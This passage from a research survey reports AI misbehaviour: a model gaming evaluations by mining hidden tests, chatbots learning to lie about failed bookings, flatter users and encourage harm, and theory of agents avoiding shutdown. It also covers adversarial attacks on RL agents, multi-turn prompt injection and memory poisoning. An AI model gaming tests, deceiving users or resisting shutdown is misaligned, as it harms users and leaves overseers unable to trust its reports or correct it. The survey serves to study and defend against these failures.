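Testing a company's most advanced models is more realistic but less controlled. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defined cheating as trying to improve the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

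In one task, Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. The first case closely fits the definition of multi-step reward hacking, because an early submission was useful mainly for the information Sol could use in later ones.

METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

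| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. The 11.3-hour figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol's abilities were not far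 beyond those of other leading models.

R&D World, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its own document on the model. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR published reports on a more serious incident, in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

METR's evaluation is good evidence that an advanced model exploits flaws in long tasks, and the experiments on MONA offer one explanation of how a model could learn to do so. But neither establishes that training on long-run reward caused the cheating. METR tested a finished model rather than comparing versions trained with different horizons, and it notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR understood the review to be about confidential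 information and did not change its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A lower rate of detected cheating would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing how the developer trained and monitored the model.

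### Reward hacking with a single step

Training on single responses also produces reward hacking. A chatbot can learn to agree with users because people rate agreement highly. In the test-writing task, the agent could also cheat entirely in the second step, by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA doesn't prevent either hack, because each takes only one step.

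With more steps, an agent can change the conditions under which it earns later rewards, for instance by blocking a camera or choosing its own tests. In the loan experiment, the ordinary agent learned two kinds of hacking. It first learned to write summaries that would have influenced almost any decision-maker. Later in training, it found a code that earned more reward but depended on the agent's own next decision.

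Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent, but this is a practical judgement, which they didn't measure. The claim also depends on what counts as a step. An agent that writes a whole program in one response can fit a long, well-hidden plan into a single step. They advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

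### Better rewards and penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

Better rewards help. Karwowski and colleagues cite research on language models in which larger reward models and more training data reduced the fall in true reward. When designers can specify the goal exactly, as in Go, the reward has no flaws to exploit. For other tasks, Karwowski and colleagues cite a proof that no proxy can be guaranteed safe from hacking unless it is trivial. Even so, some proxies may not lead to hacking in practice, because training may never find the policies that exploit them.

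Designers usually improve a reward after noticing a hack, which works only if they can recognise one. Rewarding each step for following a good process isn't enough either. Both agents in the loan experiment received this kind of reward, but the one that was also rewarded for later results learned to write summaries that looked acceptable and still carried the forbidden information.

Another common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Training then maximises

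proxy reward − β · KL(new policy, original policy)

where the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's choices differ from the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with 1,024 runs, a policy that always produces the faulty run has a KL divergence of ln 1,024, or about 6.9. It gains 0.3 in measured reward, so a β above 0.043 makes the change unprofitable.

Now suppose one of the other runs is a useful new plan with a true reward of 0.9, which the reward model scores correctly. The original agent was equally unlikely to produce it, so the plan incurs the same penalty of 6.9β but gains only 0.2. Any penalty large enough to outweigh the hack's gain also outweighs the useful plan's smaller gain. Farquhar and colleagues object more generally that distance from the original policy has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is, and that the right penalty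 strength is hard to choose when nobody can detect the hack.

The penalty works better when the original model behaves well fairly often. If the useful plan had made up 10% of the original runs, always choosing it would have a KL divergence of only 2.3. At β = 0.05, the useful plan would be worth 0.9 − 0.12 = 0.78 after the penalty, compared with 0.65 for the hack and 0.72 for no change, so training would favour the useful plan. In long tasks, however, a good new plan may require many choices that the original model rarely made, and its penalty can be as large as the penalty for a hack.

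## When does it pay a system to change its users or surroundings?

When a system's reward depends on clicks, ratings or purchases, the people who provide them are part of its environment. The system may then get more reward by changing what these people want or believe than by serving them better.

### A recommender with two steps

Suppose a video service shows a user two videos in a row, and its reward is the number of minutes watched. The user likes documentaries slightly more than celebrity gossip, but watching gossip makes the user want more of it.

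| First video | Minutes watched now | Minutes from the best second video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Gossip | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A myopic system shows the documentary, because its immediate reward is 5 and gossip's is 4. Over both steps, gossip's total reward is 12 and the documentary's is 10, so a system that counts the steps equally shows gossip. With discounting, gossip is the better choice when γ exceeds 1/3.

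Gossip scores higher only because the user's taste changes. By the user's original taste, the second gossip video would be worth 4 minutes, for a total of 8, and the documentary would be better. Changes like this aren't always bad. Music lessons, for example, can be dull at first and more rewarding once the student has learned to enjoy them. The minutes watched don't show whether a change was good or bad.

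A myopic system can change tastes too. If the first gossip video earned 6 minutes, the system would show it and the user's taste would shift. But the shift would be a by-product, since the system would have shown the video even if it had no effect on the user's taste.

### How a short-sighted learner can acquire the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that the way developers train a recommender can restore its incentive to change its users, even after they make it myopic. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive without changing the reward.

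In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Cooperation stands for any action that gives up reward now to bring about a better situation later. With γ = 0, the agent should defect.

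Ordinary training at γ = 0 almost always produced defection. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains several agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Many of the resulting agents cooperated, especially when the population was large and replacement was frequent. Agents that happened to cooperate put themselves in better situations, scored higher and were less likely to be replaced, even though no single update gave an action credit for later rewards.

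Q-learning revealed the incentive without any such selection. In three of five runs at γ = 0, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last action, the rewards it recorded for cooperating came mostly after it had just cooperated, and those for defecting came disproportionately after it had just defected. It was therefore often comparing a reward of 0 for cooperating with −0.5 for defecting, although defecting gave the higher reward whatever its last action had been.

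The same problem occurred in another test, where a system only had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero. A forecast above 0.5 for one number made the other constant at the next step. Such a forecast adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but reduces later errors. Ordinary training didn't lead the system to distort its forecasts in this way, but population-based training often did.

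Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which each article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster. The faster change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. A company that tests several myopic recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement would apply a similar kind of selection.

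The proposed remedy was to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited a different learner. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Some self-caused shifts are desirable. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to prevent crashes, which changes its own future inputs.

### Measuring changes in preference

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared myopic and long-run recommenders. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected to see. Users with some tastes also chose less randomly, which made them easier to please.

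The researchers scored each recommender's choices by three sets of tastes: those users actually developed, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained recommenders to maximise the sum of the three scores, which penalises changes to users' tastes that score well only by the new tastes.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
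|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-run system got the most engagement, but its choices had negative value when judged by the users' initial tastes. The myopic system shifted users' tastes in the same direction but less far, so planning ahead made the shift worse when the objective ignored it. When the objective penalised the shift, planning ahead helped to prevent it, and the long-run system did better than the myopic one on both of the other measures.

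The comparison somewhat favours the penalised systems, because they were trained on the same measure used to score them. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that shifting users' preferences would increase reward, and real users may respond differently. Outside a simulation, nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers trained a model to infer them from recorded choices. They then used this model to train long-run recommenders and tested them on the original simulated users. The recommender trained with the penalty scored a total of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the one trained without it. The method assumes that designers know roughly how a user's preferences lead to choices.

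### Language models trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used four kinds of conversation:

- *Therapy:* Users said they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
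- *Booking:* The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim success or talk them out of the trip.
- *Advice:* Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- *Politics:* The model learned to agree strongly with users, even when their views were extreme.

The advice task most resembles the two-step recommender. Users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the model's later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

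In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users were susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. Suppose good advice earns a reward of 1 from ordinary users and 0 from susceptible ones, and encouragement earns the reverse. Giving everyone good advice then earns 0.98 on average, encouraging everyone earns 0.02, and fitting the reply to each user earns 1. Targeting susceptible users adds only 0.02 to the average reward, and a check of randomly chosen conversations would rarely find the harmful replies.

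Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) and toxicity often showed no change after training. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another language model flagged as harmful worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lying, but the model learned to steer users away from booking.

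These models are old, and the users were also language models, so the results are weak evidence of how often current chatbots manipulate people. They are better evidence that ratings can reward manipulation and that models can learn it through training. They don't show that longer horizons make manipulation worse. The main experiments used conversations of one or two turns, and training over as many as ten steps produced no significant increase in harm. Williams and colleagues attribute the lack of an increase to unstable training, so the effect of longer horizons remains an open question.

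### When immediate approval hides delayed harm

Short-sighted training has the opposite weakness: it does not account for harm that appears after the rating. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.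 The user trial couldn't easily have caught the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of immediate reaction as the new reward.

This was OpenAI's early assessment. The company changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that users later regret, but it could also reward a chatbot for making users easier to satisfy, the same problem as with the recommender. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI did not say it would stop using binary ratings as a reward.

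*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a more specific remedy, asking for the rating after the outcome is known. In the main task, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. When no available television has 8K, an honest answer leads the shopper to buy nothing, which has a utility of 0. A false claim may please the shopper at first but leads to a purchase with a utility of −1. If the shopper buys a television that has 8K, the utility is the price of the cheapest one with 8K divided by the price paid.

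During training, a language model played the shopper and gave the feedback. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. With the alternative, *hindsight simulation*, the model also simulated the purchase and its outcome before giving feedback. Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots with 200 people, who shopped for products with assigned requirements.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
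|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so they couldn't have shown which chatbot was better. This is good evidence for hindsight feedback when a false claim is soon discovered. However, the purchases were hypothetical and the outcome was easy to check, while advice about a career or a medical treatment may take years to judge.

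Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation needn't be perfect, because the chatbot's words can't influence the simulation's errors about the outcome. A chatbot could still learn to recommend products whose quality the simulation overestimates. Rating in hindsight is also better for correcting false beliefs than for protecting preferences. The shopper's requirement stays the same throughout, but the viewer who has come to love gossip may still be satisfied afterwards. MONA instead relies on an overseer to foresee consequences that both kinds of rating may miss.

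### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Predictions can also change what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast that a road will be clear can instead make itself wrong, because drivers who hear it may fill the road.

Suppose a borrower's actual chance of default is 10% plus half the bank's forecast. If the bank forecasts 0%, then 10% of such borrowers default. A model retrained on these results forecasts 10%, and 15% default. Further retraining raises the forecast to 15%, then 17.5%, and so on towards 20%. A forecast of 20% is exactly right, although it causes half of the defaults. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces.

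The stable forecast doesn't have the lowest error. The error below is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The riskier borrower's chance of default is 40% plus half the forecast.

| | Safer borrower | Riskier borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Stable forecast | 20% | 80% |
| Default rate under it | 20% | 80% |
| Error | 0.16 | 0.16 |
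| Forecast with the lowest error | 0% | 100% |
| Default rate under it | 10% | 90% |
| Error | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The lowest error comes from pushing borrowers towards whichever outcome is easier to predict. This helps the safer borrower and harms the riskier one.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, separate the two ways of reducing error:

error after deployment = error on current data + change in error caused by the shift in data

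They call reducing the first term *learning* and reducing the second *steering*. Ordinary retraining works only on the first term. It shifts the data, but it doesn't choose a forecast because of the shift that forecast will cause. A bank that tried several models and kept the one with the lowest error after deployment would also select for steering, much as population-based training does.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite Perdomo and colleagues' theorem that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function meets certain conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error after deployment. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be well calibrated on the outcomes it causes and still have the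 highest error after deployment. So good calibration doesn't show that a forecast is harmless. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews more recent research that extends the theory to competing lenders and to reinforcement learning.

### Why long horizons favour resources and options

Some researchers expect the same incentive to apply to an agent's surroundings in general. Money, access and continued operation help with many different goals, so a capable agent might seek them whatever its reward. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises this argument. It defines the *power* of a state roughly as the average reward an agent could obtain from there by acting optimally, across many possible reward functions.

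Suppose an agent can go left to a final state, where it stays for good, or right to a junction that leads to three other final states. Every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The left state's reward averages 1/2, while the best of the three on the right averages 3/4.

Suppose an agent can go left to one final state or right to three others. If it maximises its average reward over an unlimited horizon, it should go right whenever the best final state is on the right, which is true for 75% of reward functions. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state, so left and right are equally likely to be best. If going left instead leads to shutdown and going right leads to 99 final states, a long-run agent should avoid shutdown under 99% of reward functions.

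Turner and colleagues prove that a similar tendency holds in many environments where one choice leaves open a copy of every option the other offers, plus others. They present this as a reply to critics who consider talk of power-seeking machines anthropomorphic. The agent in the example, which has no drive to survive, avoids shutdown because most of the reward functions it might be maximising give more reward for other outcomes.

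The result concerns optimal policies, but a trained agent may act far from optimally or never learn how to gain resources. Turner and colleagues leave the extension to learned policies for future work and make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible. Designers also don't choose rewards at random, and an agent rewarded only for shutting down should go left no matter how many states lie to the right.

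Even among random rewards, the action that gains more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal for a third of reward functions and the second for two-thirds, because gaining power can be a detour. The theory gives good reason to check what a long-run reward encourages an agent to acquire, but it doesn't give the probability that a trained agent will seek control.

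### A ban on long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents, including those trained by reinforcement learning, have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control. They propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

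Their case depends on the claim that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. A test can't reliably show what an agent would do with a real chance to escape control unless it gives the agent that chance, which may not be safe. If that is right, waiting for proof of dangerous behaviour could mean acting too late.

The same claim makes the rule hard to apply, because regulators would also struggle to identify "sufficiently capable" agents by testing. Controlling resources avoids some of this difficulty but requires a measure of capability. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) argues that the scale of computation is an inadequate measure for agents that do much of their computing while in use. It proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they act.

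A ban on long-term planning would also prevent useful planning, including the kind that helped Carroll and colleagues' penalised recommender protect its users' preferences. Supporters can reply that a recommender in a small simulation has no opportunity to escape control, so its success is weak evidence about an agent that has one. But the ban would not cover manipulation that needs no long plan, such as the false booking confirmations that Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to give in two-turn conversations.

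## How does manipulating a sequential agent differ from fooling a classifier?

An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by slightly changing its pixels. The same method works on an agent that acts over time, but the attacker can also wait until a wrong action would do the most damage, or steer the agent step by step into a situation it would otherwise have avoided.

### Two objectives

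An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network answer wrongly. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write the attacker's usual problem, for a classifier f and an input x, as finding an altered input x′ that solves

minimise ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the size of the change. The attack succeeds as soon as the label changes, and it doesn't affect the next input.

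Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the corresponding problem for a run of L steps:

minimise E[R(s₁ + b₁δ₁, …, s_L + b_Lδ_L)] subject to b₁ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

R is the return and δₜ is the disturbance to what the agent observes at step t. The switch bₜ is 1 if the attacker uses that disturbance and 0 otherwise, and Γ is the maximum number of steps the attacker may disturb. Without this limit, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose when to attack in a run of 100 steps. The attacker may instead want the agent to reach a chosen state g after H steps, and then minimises the distance between sₜ₊ₕ and g.

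A wrong action doesn't help the attacker unless it lowers the return or moves the agent closer to the attacker's target. In the video game Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way does no harm while the ball is far away, but loses the point when the ball is about to arrive.

Some mistakes reduce an agent's total reward more than others, and an attacker can target the most harmful ones. In the earlier task with 100 decisions, a mistake reduced the reward by 0.1 on 99 of them and by 60 on the other. A disturbance that causes one mistake at a random step reduces the reward by 0.7 on average. An attacker who knows which decision is critical can reduce it by 60 with one disturbance, about 86 times as much. Disturbing the other 99 decisions would reduce it by only 9.9.

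### Early attacks on Atari games

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, altered every frame an agent saw. They tested agents trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and measured the average return over ten runs. Changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, often cut the return by half or more.

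A change that small disappears when a computer stores the image with the usual 256 levels of brightness, so an attacker would need to alter the numbers just before they enter the network. Larger changes to a few pixels avoided this problem and did even more damage. The attacks also worked, though less well, when Huang and colleagues calculated the changes on a different network trained to play the same game, so the attacker doesn't always need a copy of the target network.

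Huang and colleagues calculated each disturbance separately, as if every frame were a new classification problem. Lin and colleagues took the sequence into account by attacking only when an agent strongly preferred its best action to its worst. They tested this on agents trained with two algorithms to play Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Chopper Command. On average, disturbing 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as disturbing all of them. An agent's preference is only a rough sign of how much its choice matters, since a badly trained agent can be confident even when its choice makes no difference.

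They also tried to steer agents to target states. The attacker used a model that predicted future frames to plan a route, altered what the agent saw so that it took the first action in the plan, and then planned again from wherever the agent ended up. In three of the five games, this succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets less than 40 steps away. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and are hard to predict. Long horizons are also a problem for the attacker, because its plan depends on a learned model. The targets were states that random actions could reach, so the experiment shows that steering is possible but doesn't measure how easily an attacker could cause a disaster.

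### The attacker's own decision problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put such attacks into a general form. The true state is s, but the attacker shows the agent a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such as all positions within a metre of the real one. The agent chooses its action from ŝ, and the world then changes according to s. If the agent's policy π is fixed, its value under the worst possible attacker satisfies

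V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · E[r + γV(s′)]

where r is the reward and s′ the next true state after action a. The minimum covers everything that follows, so the attacker may pass up immediate damage in order to do more later.

An attacker can learn to manipulate a sequential agent through ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker's actions are the false observations it feeds the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trained attackers this way against four simulated walking or hopping robots. The attacker needed to run the agent many times but didn't need to see inside the agent's network.

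| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change to each action | Attacker trained on whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |

An attacker trained to find the changes that matter later does more damage than one that changes the agent's action as much as possible at every step. The trained attacker made Ant and HalfCheetah move backwards, while the strongest earlier attack only brought them almost to a halt. Random noise had little effect on Ant, so a test with noisy sensors would have made that agent look safe.

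An agent can have this weakness even without a neural network. In the 2021 paper, an agent in a small grid had an exact table of the best action in every cell, but an attacker who shifted its apparent position by one cell could still make it walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembered its earlier observations and actions avoided almost all of this harm, probably because an agent that knows roughly where it has been can more easily discount a single false position.

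### Why protecting each step may not protect the return

If 98% of a classifier's answers are correct and no permitted disturbance can change them, its accuracy under attack is at least 98%. An agent with 98% of its decisions protected in the same way has no such simple guarantee, because an attack on one of the other 2% can take it into states that nobody has checked.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained Atari agents to keep the same preferred action when every pixel changes by up to one brightness level, and then calculated the percentage of actions that were certain not to change. In Pong it was 100%, so the return was guaranteed too. It was 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. None of the attacks they tried noticeably lowered the return in BankHeist or RoadRunner, but a better attack might.

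They also proved a bound that holds for any policy. Let D be the largest share of an agent's action probability that a disturbance can move to other actions in any state. The loss of value is at most

2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D

where R_max is the largest reward in a single step. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, the number in front of D is about 19,800, but the whole return can't exceed 100. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless D is below about 0.5%. At γ = 0.9, D can be as high as 5.5%. The longer the horizon, the steadier each decision has to be for this guarantee to mean anything, though a particular agent may do much better than the bound.

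The best policy without an attacker can also be among the worst with one. An example from the same paper has three states and two actions, and which action earns a reward of 1 depends on the state. A policy that always chooses correctly has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. If an attacker can make any state look like any other, it can make this policy always choose wrongly and earn 0. A policy that picks at random doesn't depend on the observed state, so its value is 50 with or without an attack. Few real attackers could disguise every state, but the example shows why designers can't train the best policy for ordinary conditions and expect it to be robust.

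### Opponents and false rewards

Some attackers can't alter what an agent observes, but they can act in the same environment. For example, an opponent in a game changes the true state with legal moves, and the agent sees the result accurately.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to defeat KataGo, a Go program stronger than the best human players. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well by ordinary standards. Its most successful strategy was to get KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surround the group. KataGo didn't recognise the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned the strategy and won with it too. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, so it had probably seen very few positions like these.

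*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attack, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. A program can therefore be extremely strong on average and still lose reliably to an opponent who chooses which positions it faces.

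Outsiders can also interfere earlier, by corrupting rewards during training. The 2021 paper compares this to data poisoning in supervised learning, where an attacker plants false training examples. A false label mainly affects the model's answers to similar inputs, whereas a false reward can change decisions the agent makes long before it reaches that reward.

Suppose an agent can take a route worth 10 or another worth 8, and an attacker adds 3 to the reward for one state 20 steps along the second route. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this raises the second route's value by 3 × 0.99²⁰, or about 2.5, so the agent learns to choose it. A developer who examined the rewards recorded near where the routes split would find nothing wrong. The agent's choice is justified by the rewards it received, so this isn't reward hacking.

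### Attacks on language-model agents over many turns

A language-model agent reads web pages, emails and files that other people wrote. In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text there that the agent mistakes for instructions. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks that use a single message with attacks that unfold over several turns. It has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. A group of language models plans each attack and adapts it to the agent's responses.

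In the comparison below, the agent has an ordinary task, and the attacker tries to make it carry out a harmful one as well. In the last column, a small classifier also checks the agent's tool outputs for malicious instructions.

| Agent | Single message | Up to five turns | Up to five turns, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 12.7% |
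| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The extra turns helped the attacker against most agents. Against GPT-5.1, the success rate was 2.1% with a single message and 21.5% with the longer attack, so a single-message test can be very misleading. But the longer attack also adapted to each agent, while the single message followed a standard template. Repeating the template wouldn't explain the GPT-5.1 result, since five independent attempts at 2.1% would succeed at least once only about 10% of the time, but a better single message might have narrowed the gap.

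The detector in this table greatly reduced attack success against every vulnerable agent, so Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that defences built for single-turn attacks don't reliably transfer to long ones is too pessimistic in its case. The conclusion fits *tool chaining* much better. In tool chaining, a malicious user asks for a series of actions that look harmless separately but do harm together, so checks on one message or action at a time are poorly suited to stopping it. It succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73.3% of cases, even though the same model resisted every attack in the table. Reminding the model to be safe lowered the rate to 57.9%, and a classifier that screened the user's messages lowered it to 46.7%.

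The models in *AgentLAB* date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) notes a related weakness in defences trained on whole conversations, which tend to work less well when an interaction runs longer than those in training.

More turns can also help an attacker when the agent remembers nothing. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), an attacking model could see the agent's earlier responses and adapt, but the agent started afresh each round. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 7.9–16.8% within 15 rounds. With a constant 1% chance per round, repetition alone would succeed 14% of the time within 15 rounds, so these totals don't show how much the attacker gained by adapting. An attacker could also keep trying inputs on a classifier until one works.

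### One false memory

Stored memory lets a single attack affect tasks that begin long afterwards. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed one malicious instruction in the result of a tool call and then followed the agent through later sessions. Each session began with an empty conversation, so the instruction could affect it only through what the agent retrieved from memory. The agents used GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, on tasks that included office work, travel and banking.

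Yang and colleagues first used a standard instruction, which affected later sessions in 15% to 46% of runs. They then had a language model revise the instruction for each memory system. The results for the revised instructions were:

| Memory system | Agent obeyed in the session where it read the instruction | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one later task affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 44% | 71% |
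| Graphiti | 4% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 26% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 25% | 30% | 67% |

With A-MEM, revision lowered the immediate success rate from 25% to 19% but raised the share of later tasks affected from 21% to 44%. A test that stopped after the first session would have made the more harmful instruction look safer.

An agent must retrieve a stored instruction before it can have any effect. Graphiti stored the instruction in nearly every run, but agents retrieved it in only about a third of later tasks. The instruction could also spread. When an agent obeyed it, the record of that session could enter memory as a new copy, which might make the instruction look like an established practice. Revised instructions produced more copies and more harm, but copies can be a result of successful attacks as well as a cause.

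In another test, agents worked on tasks from all four areas after storing about 48 harmless conversations. The instruction then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. A false entry competes with more entries when the memory is fuller. But 45% of runs with Memora still had at least one affected task, so a low rate per task can add up over long use.

Results from other studies depend heavily on what the attacker can do. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents without defences got 91–97% of ordinary tasks right, but poisoned memories moved 55–67% of their responses towards the attacker's goal. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack with a success rate above 70% on most datasets was tested largely in idealised conditions. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), some attacks assume direct access to the memory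 store, and another has to save the same text hundreds of times. The attacker in *MemoryDojo* is more realistic because it controls only one piece of text that the agent reads while working.

### What defences cost

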